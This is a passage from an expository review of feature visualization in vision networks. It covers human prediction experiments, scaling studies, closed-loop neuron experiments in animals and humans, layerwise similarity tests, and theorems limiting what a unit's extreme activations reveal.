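Zimmermann and colleagues excluded anyone who failed their attention checks, and the two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers when they did the task themselves, so carelessness doesn't explain the weak results. The choice of channel mattered more. Participants did well on a few channels, such as one that apparently responded to yellow and black, and close to chance on most others. They also did better when the channel's activation differed more between the two covered copies. A square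 of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that drives a channel, so some trials may have been harder than the underlying question.

### Newer and larger networks

GoogLeNet's successors are larger, more accurate and often trained on more images. A larger network might devote a separate unit to each feature, which would make its units easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea on nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

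A later study used Borowski's task again, with nine strong and nine weak references for each unit and test photographs from opposite ends of the activation range. It collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed its quality checks. With photographs as references, people answered about 80% of trials correctly for all nine networks, although the networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs scored lower. Synthesized images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both, and they tended to help less for more accurate networks.

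The comparison of synthesized images is harder to interpret because researchers developed the 2017 method mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term so that the images activated units comparably in each network, but they could not retune everything. They also found no generally accepted way to synthesize images for vision transformers and decided against the one published procedure they considered. GoogLeNet's advantage may therefore partly reflect the method's development on that network. This doesn't affect the results for photographs, which involve no synthesis settings.

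Synthesized images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more useful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, and among the other networks only GoogLeNet's were as useful. Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye that adversarially trained networks produce clearer images, and in this experiment people also made better predictions with them. Even for the adversarially trained network, photographs were far more useful than synthesized images.

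The most worrying result came when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder for two networks. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of activation, so only one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthesized ones. The distribution of activations was smooth with a single peak, so the researchers saw no sign that the slightly weaker photographs activated the units for different reasons. Most of a unit's activity lies well below its extremes, as with the curve detector, and pictures of the extremes gave people little help in predicting it.

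### Replies to the prediction experiments

One possible defence is that researchers seldom use synthesized images alone. *Feature Visualization* displays them beside dataset examples, and *Curve Detectors*, which appeared before these experiments, treats them as one of several kinds of evidence. The occlusion experiment partly tested this practice by showing one group five photographs and four synthesized images together. That group was about as accurate as people who saw only one kind. But participants spent only about four to nine seconds on each trial and couldn't investigate as Cammarata and colleagues did, for example by drawing new stimuli or inspecting the weights. The experiments measure how much the images convey by themselves, which is a narrower question than whether they help in an investigation.

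Cammarata and colleagues also describe reading these images as "a bit of a skill". Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay participants, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the results. Months of work on one family of units may give a different kind of expertise, but nobody has tested people with that experience in this way.

In the MACO study described earlier, Fel and colleagues used the occlusion task and found that MACO's images helped where those of the 2017 method did not. VITAL's images also did well in a smaller study of the same kind. The poor results of the 2017 images therefore may not apply to activation maximization in general. But a fair comparison also needs a group that sees dataset examples, since these performed best in Borowski's experiment, and Fel's control group saw no reference images.

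Another reply is that single units may be the wrong thing to test. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed each feature corresponds to a single unit. If a feature is spread over many units, people may fail to understand the individual units even though the pictures are accurate. Gorton (2024) re-examined the early layers of GoogLeNet, including its curve detectors, with sparse autoencoders and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. This supports the criticism of single units, but it doesn't show that synthesized images of the new features would help people more than photographs of them.

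### Recording from mice and monkeys

Neuroscientists began using activation maximization to find preferred stimuli for real neurons, the problem that had occupied Hubel and Wiesel. A brain does not provide gradients, so experimenters first build a network that imitates the neuron and then use the network's gradients. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023) calls this a closed-loop experiment:

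1. The experimenters show an animal natural images and record how its neurons respond.
2. They train a convolutional network to predict the responses.
3. They synthesize images that maximize the network's prediction for a particular neuron.
4. They show these images to the animal and record the same neuron again.

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo applied this method to V4, an intermediate stage of the visual cortex, in three macaques. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a later analysis of their recordings, describes a natural set of 640 greyscale images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, placed on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers modelled each recording site from AlexNet's activations and synthesized patterns that should "stretch" the site's response. They showed every image at least 31 times and averaged the responses, because a neuron's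 response to the same image varies. The synthesized patterns drove activity in V4.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes. Their network had three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a separate linear readout for each. They synthesized images to excite the neurons overnight and showed them to the same neurons the next day. An abstract of the work, *Inception in visual cortex*, reports that these images drove their target cells significantly better than the comparison images.

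According to Medical Xpress (2019), the researchers expected the images to show simple edges, but some neurons preferred checkerboards or sharp corners. In images synthesized from an artificial network, checkerboards often come from strides and pooling, so a cautious researcher might have dismissed them as artifacts. Recording the neurons' responses provided a way to test whether the preference was real.

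Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used no model of the neuron. They searched the codes of an image generator like the one Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had used for artificial networks. Each experiment began with 40 images of random textures. A macaque saw each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded a site in its inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The program kept the ten codes whose images produced the strongest responses, made 30 new ones by mutating and recombining codes, and repeated this for up to 250 generations.

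They first tried the procedure on CaffeNet, where they could check whether it worked. For units in four layers, most of the evolved images produced stronger activations than any of more than 1.4 million photographs. They then ran 46 experiments on six monkeys. Responses to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of them, while responses to a fixed set of reference images stayed stable or declined slightly. The strongest response to evolved images was significantly higher than the strongest response to natural images in 24 experiments, and significantly lower in one.

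For one neuron, searches on different days all produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. When Ponce and colleagues later showed the neuron 2,550 natural images, five of the ten most effective showed a monkey's head and torso. These photographs make the evolved shape much easier to interpret, although no photographs of monkeys had guided the search. In one of the few experiments where natural images did better, the site responded slightly more to pictures of a familiar animal-care worker in a mask and gown than to the evolved images, so the search had missed at least one better stimulus.

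### What a strong response leaves open

In an artificial network, the program that synthesizes an image measures the unit's activation at every step. With a real neuron, the main question is whether the image activates it. An image that excites a model of the neuron could exploit a flaw in the model, as an adversarial example does, and fail to excite the real neuron. The experiments of Bashivan and Walker therefore test whether the model remains accurate for images unlike those it was trained on, and Ponce's experiment tests whether a search can succeed with noisy measurements. None of these experiments tests whether a person who sees the image understands the neuron.

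One strong stimulus does not describe everything a neuron responds to, and later experiments have begun to address this. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) used the same neuron to guide two parallel searches, each with a different image generator. Comparing the results can help separate what the neuron prefers from what the generator tends to produce, much as Yosinski and colleagues compared pictures made with different priors. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) also synthesized the images that should excite macaque neurons least. Many neurons respond to some degree to most images, and their weakest responses can reveal a second kind of selectivity that a preferred image does not show.

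*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) examined which image changes neurons in mouse V1 tolerate. It synthesized varied images that should still excite a neuron and compared them with versions of the neuron's preferred image altered in random directions. The randomly altered images were closer to the preferred image, pixel by pixel, but produced only 55% of the response, so the neurons tolerated particular changes and were sensitive to others. Berkes and Wiskott had investigated the same kind of tolerance in a model of the visual cortex in 2002, but the 2026 study could check its predictions in living animals.

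### Human visual cortex

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so studies of human vision usually rely on functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small volumes of brain tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart reduced the activations of Inception V3 to about 78,000 numbers per film frame and used linear regression to predict each voxel's response from them. They then treated the regression weights as an extra layer of the network and maximized its outputs with a version of the 2017 method.

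Images for voxels known to respond to faces contained eyes and mouths, and images for voxels known to respond to scenes contained buildings and streets. Images for voxels in the early visual cortex had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field that each voxel covers. These results agree with decades of earlier research, an outside check that most units in an artificial network lack.

In a direct test, Shinkle and Lescroart synthesized images for five whole brain regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for the first person, but only in the face region for the second. The researchers then made new images from the average predictions for four people and showed these images to four others. The difference was significant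 in the face region, a region that responds to bodies and an early visual area.

Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, used synthesized images to find out which layers of GoogLeNet correspond to which parts of the brain. Photographs are poorly suited to this because two photographs that one layer represents similarly tend to have similar representations in neighbouring layers too. The researchers started with 16 images that each activated a channel and changed them until the pattern of similarities among them differed as much as possible from layer to layer. When 30 people viewed the images in a scanner, most layers matched limited areas of the cortex, and these areas overlapped less than they did with photographs. The evidence came entirely from the measured responses, so these images, unlike a preferred image, did not need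 to be interpretable.

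## Measurements inside the network and formal limits

Two images can excite a unit equally through different parts of the network. The unit described earlier, which adds max(0, 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂) and max(0, −3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂), outputs 50 for both (6, 8) and (−6, −8), but each image activates a different hidden unit. If every photograph resembled (6, 8) and the search ended at (−6, −8), the synthesized image would be a poor guide to how the network handles photographs.

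*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether something similar happens in GoogLeNet. It also proved limits on what anyone can infer about a unit from its extremes alone.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues studied class logits because researchers know what each logit is supposed to detect. They reasoned that a good visualization of the "cat" logit should contain cat features and therefore activate much the same neurons as cat photographs in the layers leading up to the logit.

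For each layer, they compared the activations of two images using Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 if both images put the layer's neurons in the same order, from least to most active, and is close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.31, 0.40 and 0.30, the score would be 0.1. The score is 1 when visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do.

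Comparing all the ImageNet validation photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers drew ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each with the 2017 method. They left out photographs that GoogLeNet misclassified and computed only a sample of the correlations. Cosine similarity is faster to compute, so they also used it to make every comparison for the ten classes, and got the same result.

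The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In many of them, photographs of cats were as similar to photographs of pizza or airplanes as to visualizations of cats. The score rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored badly just because they were unlike the training data, so the researchers replaced the photographs in the two baselines with unfamiliar ones from two datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that are not ImageNet classes. With both datasets, activations for photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than activations for visualizations were to those for photographs, except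 in the last few layers.

This rules out unfamiliar subject matter as the cause, but both sets consist of photographs, with natural textures and a natural spectrum. Synthetic images may differ from photographs in a more general way. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) found differences in hidden activations between real photographs and AI-generated ones, and found them again with another network, dataset and image generator. These generators are designed to produce realistic images, so a visualization could easily differ more from photographs.

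### What a low score implies

A low score in a layer means that the visualization doesn't reproduce the activity that photographs typically produce there. The visualization therefore shouldn't be used to infer which features in that layer lead the network to label a photograph of a cat as "cat".

The correlation weights every neuron in the layer equally, whether or not the logit depends on it, so a low score doesn't show that the features in the image are irrelevant to the logit. If a logit depends on 20 of a layer's 500 channels, a visualization could activate those 20 exactly as photographs do and still get a low score because of the other 480. Weighting each neuron by its relevance to the logit, as VITAL does for hidden neurons, would give a fairer test.

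The comparison also depends on position, because neurons at different positions count separately even when they share a filter. A visualization with the right features in unusual places therefore scores as less similar. Photographs of the same class vary in layout too, which lowers $r_{\text{same}}$. In a few layers, $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ differed by less than 0.01, and Geirhos and colleagues omitted these layers because dividing by such a small difference would have made the score meaningless.

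Supporters of feature visualization could add that a picture meant to separate causes from correlates should activate the network differently than a photograph does. An image for "airplane" that leaves out the sky differs from most photographs of airplanes. This could explain a score well below 1, but it is a weaker explanation for scores near 0 in the middle layers. Some channels there respond to parts of objects, so wings and wheels should make an airplane image at least somewhat more similar to photographs of airplanes than a photograph of a pizza is.

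The rise in similarity in the last third of the layers is weak evidence for the method. The search raises the logit directly, and the last layers feed into the logit, so some similarity there is almost guaranteed.

A high score wouldn't establish that an image is a good explanation either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score highly, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

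The evidence covers ten classes, one network and one way of making the images. Geirhos and colleagues used the Lucent library, usually with 512 steps, far fewer than Olah and colleagues had used. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that other networks might give different results.

### Images that score better

*Feature Accentuation* applied a similar test to images that start from a photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a method that begins with a photograph $x_0$ and maximizes

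$$a(x) - \lambda \, \| f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \|$$

where $f_\ell$ stands for the activations of an early layer. The second term keeps those activations close to the photograph's. The search uses Fourier coordinates and averages over 16 random transformations at every step, applying the same ones to the photograph.

The paper measured similarity with the Pearson correlation, averaged over all layers. Ordinary visualizations again did poorly. The accentuated images correlated better with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another, and the paper calls them "supernatural".

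An image that exaggerates what a class has in common can produce activations more similar to those of real photographs than the photographs' activations are to each other. For example, if the activations for each photograph are the sum of a pattern common to the whole class and an unrelated individual pattern of equal variance, the activations for two photographs have a correlation of 0.5. An image that produced only the common pattern would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them.

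Part of the success is automatic, because the search starts from a photograph and the second term penalizes departures from it. Starting from a photograph wasn't enough on its own, though. With λ set to zero, the images drifted toward something like ordinary visualizations and the similarity fell. A moderate λ worked best, since with a very large one the similarity was excellent in the early layers but deteriorated in the later ones.

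The paper also shows how an image of this kind can mislead. When the search raised the logit for "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, it changed the photograph substantially, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. A viewer might think that the network had detected something like a bus in part of the iguana. To prevent this, the paper displays the changes only where a separate attribution method found that the original photograph had contributed to the logit.

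In a related comparison for VITAL, Görgün and colleagues took ResNet-50's activations in the layer before the logits for photographs and synthesized images of five dog breeds, and reduced them to points on a plane. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Images from the 2017 method collapsed onto a single point away from all of them, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the correct clusters. VITAL's objective optimizes for something close to this, so the result is little evidence of whether the images explain the network. DeepInversion's images also fell in the correct clusters, although it was hard to recognize a dog in them, so an image can produce activations similar to a photograph's without looking like one to a person.

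Fel compared MACO with other methods using a "plausibility score", which measures the distance in the network's intermediate layers between visualizations and photographs of the same class. Fel cautioned that no score in the evaluation, including this one, was sufficient by itself.

### Knowing only the extremes

A better image prior might improve the similarity score, but it can't remove the limits that Geirhos and colleagues proved. Their theorems assume a perfect search that returns the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. Input values and activations all lie between 0 and 1. The researcher may use any rule to predict the activation for every other input from this information. Geirhos and colleagues measure a rule by its largest error on any input.

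Predicting the value halfway between the two extremes is always possible, and the error is never more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

A small example shows why. Let $x$ be the contrast of a dog's face in an otherwise grey image, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (full contrast), and take two units:

$$a(x) = x, \qquad b(x) = 0.1x + 9\max(0, \; x - 0.9)$$

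Both units are least active at $x = 0$, with an activation of 0, and most active at $x = 1$, with an activation of 1. Their visualizations are identical:

| Contrast | Unit *a* | Unit *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit *a* responds to any visible face in proportion to its contrast, but unit *b* hardly responds unless the face is almost at full contrast. Someone who has seen only the extremes must make the same prediction for both. At a contrast of 0.9, their activations differ by 0.81, so that prediction, whatever it is, is wrong by at least 0.405 for at least one of them.

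The proofs use pairs of functions that have the same extremes but differ by $d$ at some input. Any rule that predicts a function's value from its extremes has an error of at least $d/2$ for one of the two. Geirhos and colleagues constructed one function that stays at its minimum until halfway to the maximum and another that has already reached the maximum by then, so the two differ by the full range at the halfway point.

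These functions consist of straight pieces and never decrease, so knowing in advance that a unit has either property doesn't help. Knowing that a unit is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the input increases, helps only slightly. The theorem still guarantees an error of at least a quarter of the range for some convex function with the same extremes. Units *a* and *b* are both convex, and the difference between them forces an error of about two fifths.

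An easier task is to predict only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. No rule can do this reliably for any of these kinds of function, including convex ones. At a contrast of 0.9, unit *a* is close to its maximum and unit *b* is close to its minimum.

### Assumptions that restore prediction

If a unit has a single input and its activation is a straight line, the two extremes determine the line, so every prediction is exact. A constant unit is also predictable because its activation is the same for every input.

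With two inputs, knowing that a unit is linear is no longer enough to identify it from its minimum and maximum. The units $0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1$ and $0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but for the input (1, 1), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. When each pixel has its own limits, maximizing a linear unit pushes every pixel to one end of its range, so the best image shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

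Fixing the norm of the image instead solves this. With the norm fixed at 10, the earlier unit with weights (3, 4) had a best image of (6, 8) and an activation of 50. Multiplying that image by 50 and dividing by its squared norm, 100, gives the exact weights, (3, 4), which determine the unit's activation for every image. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could also make linear units predictable. In such cases, an image prior makes the result more informative as well as easier to look at.

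For nonlinear units, a known limit on how fast the activation can change may help. Suppose the minimum of 0 is at $x = 0$ and the maximum of 1 is at $x = 1$. If the activation can't change faster than the input, it has to rise in a straight line to reach 1 at $x = 1$. If it can change twice as fast as the input, both functions in the proof satisfy the limit, and the guarantee is no better than the halfway guess. The known bounds for AlexNet are hundreds of thousands of times too loose to help, although networks trained to be 1-Lipschitz come closer to meeting the condition.

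Using photographs instead of synthesized images doesn't avoid the problem. Two units can have the same five or ten most activating photographs and behave differently on others, even very similar ones. Photographs do better in the similarity test because they are natural images, but the theorems apply to them too.

### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorems show that for any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule fails. They leave open whether training often produces such units.

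One version of the result covers trained networks, but a function counts as "trained" if it would give the lowest possible average loss on some distribution of data. Geirhos and colleagues could therefore choose the data to fit their counterexamples. Their definition doesn't require photographs or gradient descent, both of which may favour some functions over others.

The researchers replied that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They left open how often networks trained on real photographs learn them, because answering that would require a much better theory of which functions gradient descent finds.

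In prediction experiments, participants who saw synthesized images did better than chance, which suggests that ordinary units are not the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorems. A person's way of reading the images may work for the units in one network, but it would fail for some other possible unit, and the person can't tell from the image which kind of unit it is. Still, unfavourable functions matter less if networks seldom contain them. The theorems also concern the largest error at any input, including meaningless noise, while researchers mostly want predictions about photographs.

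The theory suggests that people should understand units better the closer those units are to linear. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which they had data on how accurately people predicted activations. They started searches from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient, which is constant for a linear unit, changed direction from one step to the next.

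Units whose gradients turned less in the first steps were easier for people to predict, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy. The correlation weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps, and accuracy was essentially uncorrelated (0.02) with how far the whole search strayed from a straight line. The researchers called this evidence preliminary, and a correlation of −0.36 leaves most of the variation between units unexplained.

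Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a model can alter its visualizations without changing its ordinary behaviour.

### Exploring and confirming

Researchers could respond to these results by saying that they use the images to form hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They recommend feature visualization for exploring what a unit might detect, but not for confirming it. They also recommend combining it with dataset examples and applying the similarity test to every new method.

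The early literature partly supports the reply. Erhan and colleagues hoped only for a "good first-order representation" of a unit, and Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. But Olah and colleagues also claimed that optimization separates the causes of behaviour from mere correlations, which is a confirmatory claim. The similarity test and the theorems count against that claim much more than against the more modest statements.

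The work on curve detectors used synthesized images to form a hypothesis and tested it with hand-drawn curves, which could have failed to excite the channel. The drawings also showed how the channel behaved between its extremes, which a visualization can't show. *Probing the Probes* makes a similarly limited claim about its images for concept directions. It describes exaggerated features related to each concept as "suggesting a degree of alignment" and compares them with the photographs that best match each direction.

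Recent methods include an explicit confirmatory step. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) starts with a hypothesis about the concept a neuron detects, generates new images of that concept, and calculates the activation rate, which is the share of those images that activate the neuron above a threshold set at the top 1% of its activations. This test can reject a wrong hypothesis, but it may miss one that is too narrow. For example, a neuron that detects fur in general could have a high activation rate for "dog", and only images of other furry things would reveal the mistake.

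*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a similar procedure for neurons in the monkey visual system. It turns a verbal hypothesis into prompts for an image generator and checks whether the resulting images raise or lower the neuron's activity as predicted. The procedure searches over small shifts, rotations and changes of scale to fit each image to the neuron's receptive field, the region of the picture to which it responds. This search could raise the activity even if the hypothesis were wrong, so the procedure also applies it to randomly chosen natural images as a control.

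Synthesized images can also be used to test models that make numerical predictions. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) used accentuated photographs to test models of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. Such models are getting better at predicting responses to natural images, but accurate predictions don't show that a model works the way the brain does.
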